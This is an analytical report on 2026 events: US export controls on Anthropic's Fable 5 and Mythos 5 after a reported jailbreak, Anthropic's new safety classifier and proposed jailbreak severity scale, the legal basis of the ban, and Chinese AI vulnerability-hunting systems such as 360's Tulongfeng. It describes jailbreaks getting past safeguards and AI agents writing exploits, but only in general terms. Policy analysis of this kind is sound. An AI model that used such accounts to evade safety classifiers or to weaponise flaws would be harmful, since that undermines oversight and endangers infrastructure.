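The better argument for the government rests on the risk of future jailbreaks. Amazon had found one gap within days of the launch, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. On this view, the government acted on a warning sign and did not have to wait for proof of harm. But the risk remained on 30 June, when Lutnick let Fable 5 return. By then Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation, which is useful but does not rule out a universal jailbreak.

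### The new classifier

Anthropic's main technical change was an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with Fable 5 and blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic worked with the government on the new version and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

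Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. It prohibits uses such as ransomware and sabotage of power stations. It also blocks work that security professionals do every day but that attackers could use to do great harm, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. This second block is meant to last until Anthropic has better ways of checking who is asking. It allows some lower-risk work, including searches for flaws that other models can already find, and intends to allow ordinary debugging and patching.

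Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it catches more of the dangerous ones. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got past the blocks only on requests within this margin, and did not unlock the abilities it wanted to protect.

The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the 99%. The benefit may also be small, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifier blocks a request, and Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in the Amazon report.

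### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. Anthropic published a draft in early July (Mitchell, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, 2026). The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate flaws (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026).

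| What the scale measures | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers much more than existing tools and models do |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack or many targets |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to turn into a working attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but cannot lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and it is rated level 0, however widely known or easy to use it is.

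Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4j flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule makes sense, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only provides what a free tool already provides. It also makes the severity of a jailbreak of an American model depend partly on how good the freely available models are, including Chinese ones.

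If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain, which would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. That is a reason to have someone other than the model's developer do the scoring, though not a reason to reject the scale. The hardest part of scoring is judging what the weaker models can do, and a developer threatened with a shutdown has an obvious interest in finding that they can do a lot.

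### The legal basis of the letter

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

Lutnick's directive was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a specified export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the proposed rule and public comments that BIS usually requires. Commerce had regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security explains. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

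Lawyers at first had to guess which powers Lutnick had used, and Just Security suggested his authority over exports that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Once the letter became public, it turned out that he had cited two other provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
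- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both provisions apply only when something is exported. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, and the regulations call this a deemed export. For example, if a company releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

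The letter therefore relied on two claims that Commerce had not made before. The first was that the model itself is controlled technology, whereas the Biden administration's rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. The second was that using the model over the internet counts as receiving that technology. According to Mayer Brown, the definition of technology seems to require a controlled item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use, but the letter did not identify one.

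Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Kessler's testimony dealt with is-informed letters in general, so it does not really answer the question about section 4817.

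### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the text goes to Anthropic's servers and a text reply comes back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. For years, BIS had told companies that similar arrangements were not exports.

In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that export regulations did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. It added that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. This may help explain why an American AI company had no system for checking nationality in 2026.

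A second BIS opinion, from 2011, concerned foreign administrators at a cloud company who might see controlled technology that customers had stored there. BIS decided that the company was not the exporter, so it was not making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized this reasoning because the deemed export rule exists to cover people who have not exported anything in the ordinary sense. The opinion is less relevant to Anthropic because it concerns customers' technology, not the provider's own product.

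The closest match is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), in which the Bureau (BIS) found no export of software when foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. DeButts (2014) wrote that this answered the remaining questions about how companies could legally offer such services abroad. But BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could argue that this caveat applies to Fable 5, because an AI model can produce new technical information, unlike a program that only processes what the user sends it.

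Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a version of this argument that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested. If an answer contains information that someone needs to develop a controlled item, giving that answer to a foreigner could be a release of technology. This seems the most promising theory for the government, since it does not depend on anyone receiving the weights. It would justify controls on particular outputs, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, even for a person in Canada drafting a contract.

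Commerce could also cite the risk of distillation by foreign users, but the Harvard essay finds a weakness in this argument too. The deemed export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out much of the source code from it. BIS has also written that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as a release for AI models but not for other software.

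Congress had been trying to close this gap. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) said that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the law as a separate activity alongside exports and transfers, and would let Commerce regulate it where use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

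Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needed more authority. The bill is good evidence of what House members believed, but it does not prove that BIS lacked the authority, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, makes the milder claim in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that current controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power. The advisory opinions are not conclusive either, because they answered particular companies' questions, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations.

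Together, though, these documents make the letter's central claim look weak for ordinary users. The claim is much stronger for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, which a rival would need to run the model. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, unlike in its earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

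No court ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to the model they used. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The dismissal left Commerce free to claim the same powers again.

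Lawmakers have since sought clearer powers. A House bill unveiled in July, after an incident involving an OpenAI model, would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule limiting remote access to advanced AI chips and servers from certain countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule covers hardware, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export. Unlike the Anthropic letter, it was issued openly and aimed at particular countries.

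### A worldwide ban for a risk from a few countries

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide scope "without precedent".

A practical argument for the broader ban is that a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to get around from Singapore or Dubai, much as Chinese companies had once reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic would also have had the same problem checking users' nationality, so it might have had to shut the models down anyway.

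But a ban on all foreigners has much the same weakness. An intelligence service that can pose as a Singaporean company can also pose as an American one, or steal an American's password. Even if Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, the ban would have let a spy with a convincing American identity keep using a model that the government considered unsafe, while locking out a Canadian programmer. Because the jailbreak worked the same way for every user, temporarily suspending Fable 5 for everyone would have fitted the stated risk better, though export law is poorly suited to ordering such a suspension because it regulates what goes to foreigners.

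The decision to include Mythos 5 is even harder to justify from what is publicly known. Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected defenders. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who were presumably among the people best able to repair the safeguards. Lutnick restored their access after two weeks.

The ban's most obvious damage was to US allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, The Next Web reported. Glasswing had expanded to organisations in more than 15 countries only ten days before the letter, and when Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5, he chose American organisations. An allied government could reasonably conclude that its friendship with Washington had brought it neither an exemption nor a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised concerns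 about the concentration of AI in few hands, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Resilient Cyber noted that the ban had prompted discussion of open-source models and of countries having their own AI.

China lost little directly, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. But Chinese officials who wanted the country to build its own models could now cite the US decision to cut off allies along with rivals over a jailbreak whose results a Chinese model could reproduce. Chinese developers could make a similar argument to customers abroad. A bank in Jakarta that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has to worry about the model's quality and security, but neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off.

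## China's own bug-finding systems and official policy, April to September 2026

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from Chinese companies, but several were already building AI systems to look for software flaws. 360 Security Technology, also known as Qihoo 360, made the boldest claims. It became known in China for antivirus software and later expanded into security for businesses and government. In April 2026 it reported that its AI had found nearly 1,000 previously unknown flaws, and in June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, launched a product he called "China's version of Mythos".

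In September the head of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) warned that American models put China's infrastructure at risk. The MSS also receives reports of software flaws from 360 and employs hackers who could exploit them. Chinese bug-finding systems could therefore help China defend against models it cannot use, give its hackers new flaws to exploit, or do both.

### 360's claims in April

In the weeks around the Mythos announcement, 360's security subsidiary published results from its "Multi-Agent Collaborative Vulnerability Discovery System". The company had just won the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest that returned in 2026, and said the system had contributed to about half of the flaws it identified there. It claimed close to 1,000 flaws in total, including more than 50 high-severity ones in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and OpenClaw, an open-source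 framework for building AI agents.

Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined these claims for Natto Thoughts, a research group that covers Chinese cybersecurity. The most striking, according to SecurityWeek, was 360's claim that its agent took only minutes to find a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. Even if that is accurate, it leaves out how many other searches found nothing.

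360 also said it had found a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so 360 may have found it too.

Benincasa thought 360's abilities were significant but did not yet match the reasoning Anthropic described in Mythos Preview. He considered Google's Big Sleep a closer comparison, because 360's system seemed to speed up separate stages of the research rather than do all of it unaided. He also told Bloomberg, in a story republished by Insurance Journal, that the underlying technology was maturing even if 360 had overstated some results. 360 did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

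Ma's article *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, published in the state newspaper Global Times on 27 April, used the more flattering half of this analysis. It cited Benincasa's view that AI was becoming a scalable engine for finding flaws but omitted the disputed credit. In the same article, Zhou admitted that "we are indeed not as good as Anthropic" at building large models, but said 360 could make up for this with its long experience of flaws and attacks.

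### A team of agents on a weaker model

In June, Zhou estimated that Chinese base models, the general-purpose models on which bug-finding systems run, were 20% to 30% behind American ones. He said China must not wait for them to catch up before looking for flaws. He compared the American approach to training a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes how the team works. The agents first consider how someone might attack the program and pick out the riskiest parts. They then follow data from one file to another, looking for places where the program handles it unsafely. When they suspect a flaw, they build an isolated test environment, then write and run an exploit to confirm the flaw before the system reports it. Afterwards the agents review their work, which 360 says improves the system over time.

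Suppose an office program reads a number from a document, and a function in another source file later uses that number to decide how much data to copy. If the program never checks the number, an attacker can send a document that makes the program write outside the memory set aside for the copy. A strong model might notice the missing check while reading the code. A weaker one is more likely to lose track of the number between the two source files, so it helps to have one agent list where outside data enters the program and another follow each piece to where the program uses it.

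Anthropic also runs many copies of its model in parallel, so Zhou's contrast between a genius and a team oversimplifies. The main difference is who plans the work. Mythos Preview plans its own investigation, while 360's engineers divide the work into stages beforehand and build the company's security expertise, tools and records of old flaws into the system.

The final test is important for a system with a weaker model, which may make many bad guesses. Running the exploit rules out most of them without taking up a person's time. Repeated attempts also help, because if one attempt has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

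But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. If the model cannot recognise some kind of flaw, asking it another hundred times will not help. PentesterLab (2026), discussing AI code review, warned that agents agree too easily, fail to share decisive evidence and can repeat the same mistake at scale. It wrote that a badly designed team amounts to "30 copies of the same person". Running an exploit is also a less reliable test for logic errors.

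There is good evidence from outside China that a well-designed system can make up for some weakness in the model. The finalists in DARPA's contest used models available in 2025 to find most of the planted flaws, and AISLE's program later found the FreeBSD flaw using small models.

The evidence for Zhou's claim of "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" is much weaker for writing exploits than for finding flaws. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, and 360 probably could not have closed such a gap by organising the work differently. Zhou's figure of 20% to 30% does not help in judging this, because he did not tie it to a test, and two models with similar general scores can differ greatly on a hard task.

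### Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen

360 launched its product at a security conference in Beijing on 24 June, 12 days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The product has two parts, whose names come from a Chinese martial arts novel. Tulongfeng searches for flaws and writes exploits to confirm them. Yitianzhen defends networks by sorting through alerts, investigating the serious ones and coordinating the response.

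Zhou argued that the second part was necessary because no search will ever find every flaw. Most security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and he expected attackers to send thousands of AI agents against them. His answer was to have an AI agent deal with each alert and leave only the key decisions to human experts. In April he had compared this to the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend who pulls out a hair and turns it into many small monkeys.

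Zhou warned that China faced a "second one-way transparency", according to Leiphone's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋 周鸿祎：漏洞发现能力正成为新的战略能力*. He said the first came from foreign hacking groups that hid in Chinese networks for years, unseen by the defenders, a problem 360 spent 20 years dealing with. The second was that an opponent with a model like Mythos could now find flaws throughout China's systems while Chinese companies still relied on a few experts working by hand.

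Zhou praised the United States for setting up Project Glasswing but complained that China was not part of it. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as saying that American organisations could use Mythos to scan for China's flaws while the Chinese could not "catch a glimpse" of the model. Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that a Chinese equivalent would give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", much as nuclear states deter one another.

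Ten days after the Mythos announcement, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) reported that others in the industry were already using the comparison with nuclear weapons. The newspaper expected the model to hurt traditional security businesses at first but to benefit the leading Chinese companies that had their own models. Zhou has a financial interest in the comparison because he runs one of those companies, and it makes buying his product sound like a national duty.

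The comparison is also weak as an argument about deterrence. A country can show that it has a nuclear weapon without losing it, but if it reveals a zero-day to prove that it could retaliate, the software's maker will patch the flaw and the threat disappears. Both countries also use Windows, Linux and many of the same open-source components, so either can deprive the other of a flaw by reporting it to the software's maker. A system that keeps finding new flaws would be a better deterrent than any stockpile, because its owner could replace the flaws it lost. But the other government would have to believe that the system worked, and 360 has given outsiders little reason to be sure of that.

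### The industry coalition

At the same conference 360 announced a coalition called Panshi Zhidun, roughly "Shield of Rock", through which it would offer both tools first to important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou described it as China's answer to Glasswing. The first ten members were:

| Members | Main business |
|---|---|
| UnionTech, Kylin | Operating systems |
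| Phytium, Hygon | Processors |
| Biren | AI chips |
| Dameng, Baolande, Kingdee | Databases and business software |
| Hillstone | Network security |
| China Mobile's cloud service | Cloud computing |

Most of these companies make products that China wants its government offices and state companies to use instead of foreign ones. Tulongfeng could probably do the most for defence by checking these products, because Anthropic's partners have no reason to search a Chinese database or accounting program for flaws.

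The coalition left many companies in China without access to either system. In a July note from the research firm Gartner, *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) called this a "double exclusion" and advised technology chiefs in China to fix flaws faster and prepare to isolate their local systems. Access then seems to have widened. By the end of October, 360 was reporting that more than 500 companies in finance, energy, government services, manufacturing and other fields had connected to Tulongfeng for security tests. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion in June, though the two figures may not measure the same kind of access.

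### What outsiders can check

360's figures grew quickly. The April number comes from its announcements about the earlier system, and the others from announcements about Tulongfeng.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws 360 claimed | Flaws it said the authorities had confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nearly 1,000 | No figure |
| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 |
| 2 September | Over 10,000 | 212 |
| 30 October | Over 15,000 | No figure |

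The September figures appear in Caijing's *网络空间安全（天津）论坛，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026) and the October figures in its *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026). Both articles carry a notice that the text is company publicity and that readers should check it themselves.

As of June, the authorities had confirmed about 3% of the flaws 360 claimed, and as of September about 2%. 360 did not say how many flaws the authorities had examined, so these percentages don't show how many of the claimed flaws are real. The other 98% might include thousands of real flaws that no one has reviewed yet, as happened with Anthropic's reports. Still, outside firms had confirmed about 16% of Anthropic's candidates by November, even though Anthropic counts any suspected flaw as a candidate. 360 says its system tests each flaw before reporting it, which should have made its flaws easier to confirm.

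Accounts also differ on how many of the 105 confirmed flaws were high-risk. CBINews reported that regulators had confirmed all of them as high-risk, while Leiphone wrote only that the national vulnerability database had classified several that way. Leiphone's more modest claim seems safer to rely on. Neither outlet names the regulator that confirmed the flaws.

Zhou also said in June that Microsoft had acknowledged three of the system's finds: a five-year-old flaw in the Windows kernel, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel. Microsoft publishes its acknowledgements, so they are the easiest part of the record for a foreigner to check. But if the Windows flaw is the one 360 claimed in April, Microsoft credits other people with it.

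Reuters could not verify 360's claims, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Page (2026), in *Sanctioned Chinese cyber giant claims AI can rival Anthropic’s Mythos*, added that the company had published no technical evidence for them. Critics would have much less to examine from 360 than from Anthropic, which also withheld most details in April but published hashes of its findings and later a public ledger. VulnCheck used that ledger to criticize Anthropic's record.

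In October, 360 reported that Tulongfeng had come first on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software. It succeeded on 99.27%, 99.47% and 99.40% of the tasks in three runs, missing between 8 and 11 each time. This result looks easier to compare, and the list also included models or agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The headline on Caijing's article describes this as a success rate for finding flaws, but the article itself calls it a rate for reproducing them. The flaws in CyberGym are old and already public, and the system has to produce an input that triggers each one. This is useful and requires a good understanding of code, but it is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and the model may have seen some of the fixes in its training data. The test also can no longer show how much better a system is than its rivals once that system scores over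 99%.

### Other companies and state institutes

Zhou claimed that 360 was the only company to have successfully used AI agents in this way. Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging service, had already described a similar system. Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) described Blue Team Bot, a multi-agent system from its Zhuque Lab that looks for flaws and stages practice attacks. Tencent claimed 33 zero-days, far fewer than 360 did.

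In August the AI developer Zhipu relied on a single strong model instead. It said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are also the company's own figures. But three companies have now reported results from different designs, which makes it more likely that China has a real and fairly broad ability to find flaws with AI, even if one of them is exaggerating.

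Chinese state bodies assess and buy AI bug-finding systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has set up an evaluation for AI agents that find software flaws, and 360 says Tulongfeng was the first product in the country to pass. The evaluation could give buyers better evidence than a company's own claims if the institute published how the products performed.

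Technical documents leaked earlier in 2026 appeared to describe a state-backed training platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and possibly for training AI to support such attacks (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The documents do not concern 360's products, but they suggest that some part of the Chinese state was interested in using AI for the later stages of an attack, after someone has found a way in.

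### The official response

Chinese state media wrote of the "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities" of Mythos Preview, and in April the Global Times argued that China needed similar abilities. It also pointed out that China was not the only country left out. South Korean companies were not among the Glasswing partners, and the head of Germany's central bank had asked for access for all institutions the model affected.

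*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) put more weight on the distribution of power. Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, warned on 4 June that AI was concentrating power in a few technology giants and might intensify competition between countries. He thought China could play a constructive part. Eight days later, Washington cut off foreign users, including allies, which strengthened his argument.

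Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to write about the models. His article appeared on 13 September in China Cyberspace, the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates the article's title as a call to build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI.

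Chen listed six risks. The first was to "political security", by which he meant that hostile forces could cheaply produce political rumours and stir up confrontation. The second was cyberattacks, followed by espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI's effect on warfare. The order suggests that the ministry sees AI first as a problem of political control. China's chatbot rules reflect the same priority.

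In the passage on cyberattacks, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find flaws, develop malicious software and turn both into weapons, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. He warned about what the models could do but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. The intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had jointly issued a similar warning in June.

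Chen wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "vulnerability industrialization", which he described as a danger in American hands. Zhou had used nearly the same image as a selling point for 360's Tulongfeng at the June launch, when he promised that it would turn the discovery of flaws from a lucky lottery win into steady factory production. Chen did not discuss China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

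According to Martin, the CAC published an updated AI governance framework the day after Chen's article, as National Cybersecurity Week began in Jinan. The framework focuses on autonomous agents and on AI that controls robots and other machines, and treats "loss of control" as a core risk. Companies selling AI agents were also warning about this risk. On 2 September Zhou had said that an agent with permission to plan and act on its own becomes a new danger if it gets out of control, and offered 360's tools for auditing, interrupting and blocking agents.

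The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. China's compulsory rules for public AI services probably do not cover a bug-finding tool that 360 provides to selected companies, and they include no test of a model's hacking skills. The United States has a classified test of these skills, but no law requires developers to submit their models to it. Officials in both countries rely heavily on informal influence over companies, though Chinese officials have more of it.

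### Protection or a supply of flaws for spies

The defensive explanation fits much of what happened. Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-owned companies since 2025 and turned down a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos Preview. A Chinese official could want a substitute without believing that the United States was planning an attack, because American agencies might use such a model and nobody in China could run it on Chinese code first.

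China also has a lot to repair. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company QiAnXin, complained at a conference in Beijing that Chinese organisations tend to stop once they have satisfied the regulations and are poor at resisting real attacks. According to Huanqiu's *BCS 2026* (2026), he said that security takes over 15% of the technology budget in US civilian agencies but has long taken less than 2% in China. Qi sells security products, so he benefits from higher spending, and comparing federal agencies with all of China is unfair to China. However, he also put China below the world average of 3.05%. The slow repair of PHP servers in October was consistent with his complaint.

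The argument that 360's systems will help China attack others depends mainly on who learns of the flaws they find. Benincasa told Bloomberg that close ties between companies and the state mean that "improvements in discovery can translate more directly into offensive use." He pointed to the 2021 reporting rules, but on the narrower reading, those rules require 360 to report flaws in its own products, not those it finds in Windows or Office.

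360 also has a tie to the state that does not depend on how the rules are read. *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位* (Gu, 2026) reported in May that the company was again one of 11 top-level supporters of CNNVD, the vulnerability database that the MSS runs through a technical evaluation centre. The article praises 360 for continuously supplying the database with original flaws of medium and high severity. The MSS therefore has an established way to receive what 360 finds, and 360 advertises the relationship.

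The US Commerce Department put 360 on its Entity List in 2020 over alleged links to the Chinese military, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. In June 2026 the Pentagon described the company as part of China's defence industrial base, with ties to the intelligence services. 360 has consistently denied the allegations.

In his June speech, Zhou, who launched Tulongfeng, called the ability to find flaws with AI a national strategic asset that could protect infrastructure and also give an advantage in attack. He sits on China's top political advisory body but does not command the country's hackers, and a founder promoting a product may say more than the government would. Still, his speech makes it hard to maintain that Tulongfeng is purely defensive.

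360's choice of targets could help distinguish the two purposes. The products in which it has named flaws are mostly foreign or open-source, including Windows, Office, Android, OpenClaw and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. None belongs to a founding member of the coalition. There are innocent explanations for this suspicious-looking pattern. Chinese offices also use Windows and Office, flaws in famous products bring better publicity, and a Chinese database company would not want 360 to advertise its mistakes. If 360 told Microsoft promptly, the resulting patches also protected American users.

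The same flaw can be used for spying and still get fixed, depending on who hears about it and when. If 360 tells Microsoft and the MSS on the same day and Microsoft takes 90 days to release a patch, Chinese intelligence could use the flaw for three months before everyone gets the fix. No public record shows when 360 sends flaws to the ministry's database, and none of the evidence traces a flaw from Tulongfeng to a break-in. The record does show that the ministry has the opportunity to use flaws this way. The United States has not ruled out something similar with the NSA and Gold Eagle.

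Finding more flaws will not necessarily lead to more attacks. By September, the company 360 alone claimed to have found about five times as many flaws as the yearly minimum that Cary and Del Rosso had estimated for all the ministry's suppliers together, but the authorities had confirmed only 212 of them. If that gap reflects a shortage of people to check the reports, China has the same problem as the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports. The shortage would matter less to intelligence officers, who need only a few good flaws and can ignore the rest.

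### What a shortage of chips changes

Since 2022, American export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips. This has kept Chinese models behind the best American ones, though the gap has narrowed since 2025. Zhou's approach avoids training a new base model, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. 360 can instead build its agents around models that other Chinese companies have already trained.

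Searching for flaws costs little by comparison, as Anthropic's work on OpenBSD showed. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from doing so, even at several times the cost.

The shortage of computing power still affects the agents, because they compensate for a weaker model partly by making more attempts, and every attempt takes computing time. Yitianzhen needs a steadier supply because it monitors its customers' networks day and night. Zhou's approach to defence is to fight computing power with computing power, which puts the side with fewer chips at a disadvantage. The coalition includes three chip designers, Biren, Hygon and Phytium, whose products could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers if they are good enough and available in large enough numbers.

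A shortage of chips for running these systems probably hurts defenders more than attackers. A country has to protect every bank, hospital and power company, and recheck their software for flaws whenever it changes, whereas an intelligence service can focus limited computing time on a few products that its targets use.

Better base models have made the most difference in writing exploits, which attackers need and defenders can often do without. If chip controls keep Chinese base models behind, they may therefore slow the automation of Chinese attacks more than they slow the search for flaws. But the MSS has skilled people who can write an exploit by hand once a weaker model has found the flaw.

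## Chinese open-weight models and the US reaction, June to December 2026

In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model could attack simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In June the US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, but anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. By November OpenAI had models that could break into a network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into.

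The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders with access to the closed model can repair software before attackers get an equally capable tool. Once an open-weight model catches up, restricting the closed model protects much less.

### GLM-5.2 and the claim that China had caught up

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the US controls on Anthropic. By the end of the month, news sites were reporting that China had caught up with Mythos.

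Much of the excitement came from a narrow test by Semgrep, an American company that sells code-scanning software. Semgrep asked several models to find one kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open other users' records. For example, a customer viewing invoice 1041 might change the number in the web address to 1042 and see another customer's invoice. This kind of flaw doesn't cause a crash, so a model has to work out from the code who should be allowed to see each record.

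In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 got an F1 score of 39%, against 32% for Anthropic's Claude Code, and cost about $0.17 per flaw found. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are right with the share of the real flaws it finds. For example, a model that is right in half its reports and finds 32% of the flaws would score 39%. Semgrep's own product, which runs a model inside a purpose-built program, scored 53–61%.

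GLM-5.2's lead shrank in Semgrep's August results, where it scored 26.8%, its successor GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%. Semgrep warns in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that scores on this task vary from run to run. GLM-5.2's score had fallen by 12 points since June, more than its original lead over Claude Code. The difference in price looks more reliable, at $0.15 per correct report with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Opus 4.8.

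ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers could get both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 to match Mythos at finding flaws by using extra prompting. That fits Fort's earlier results with small models. This comparison, too, covered finding flaws but not exploiting them, the skill that had most worried Anthropic.

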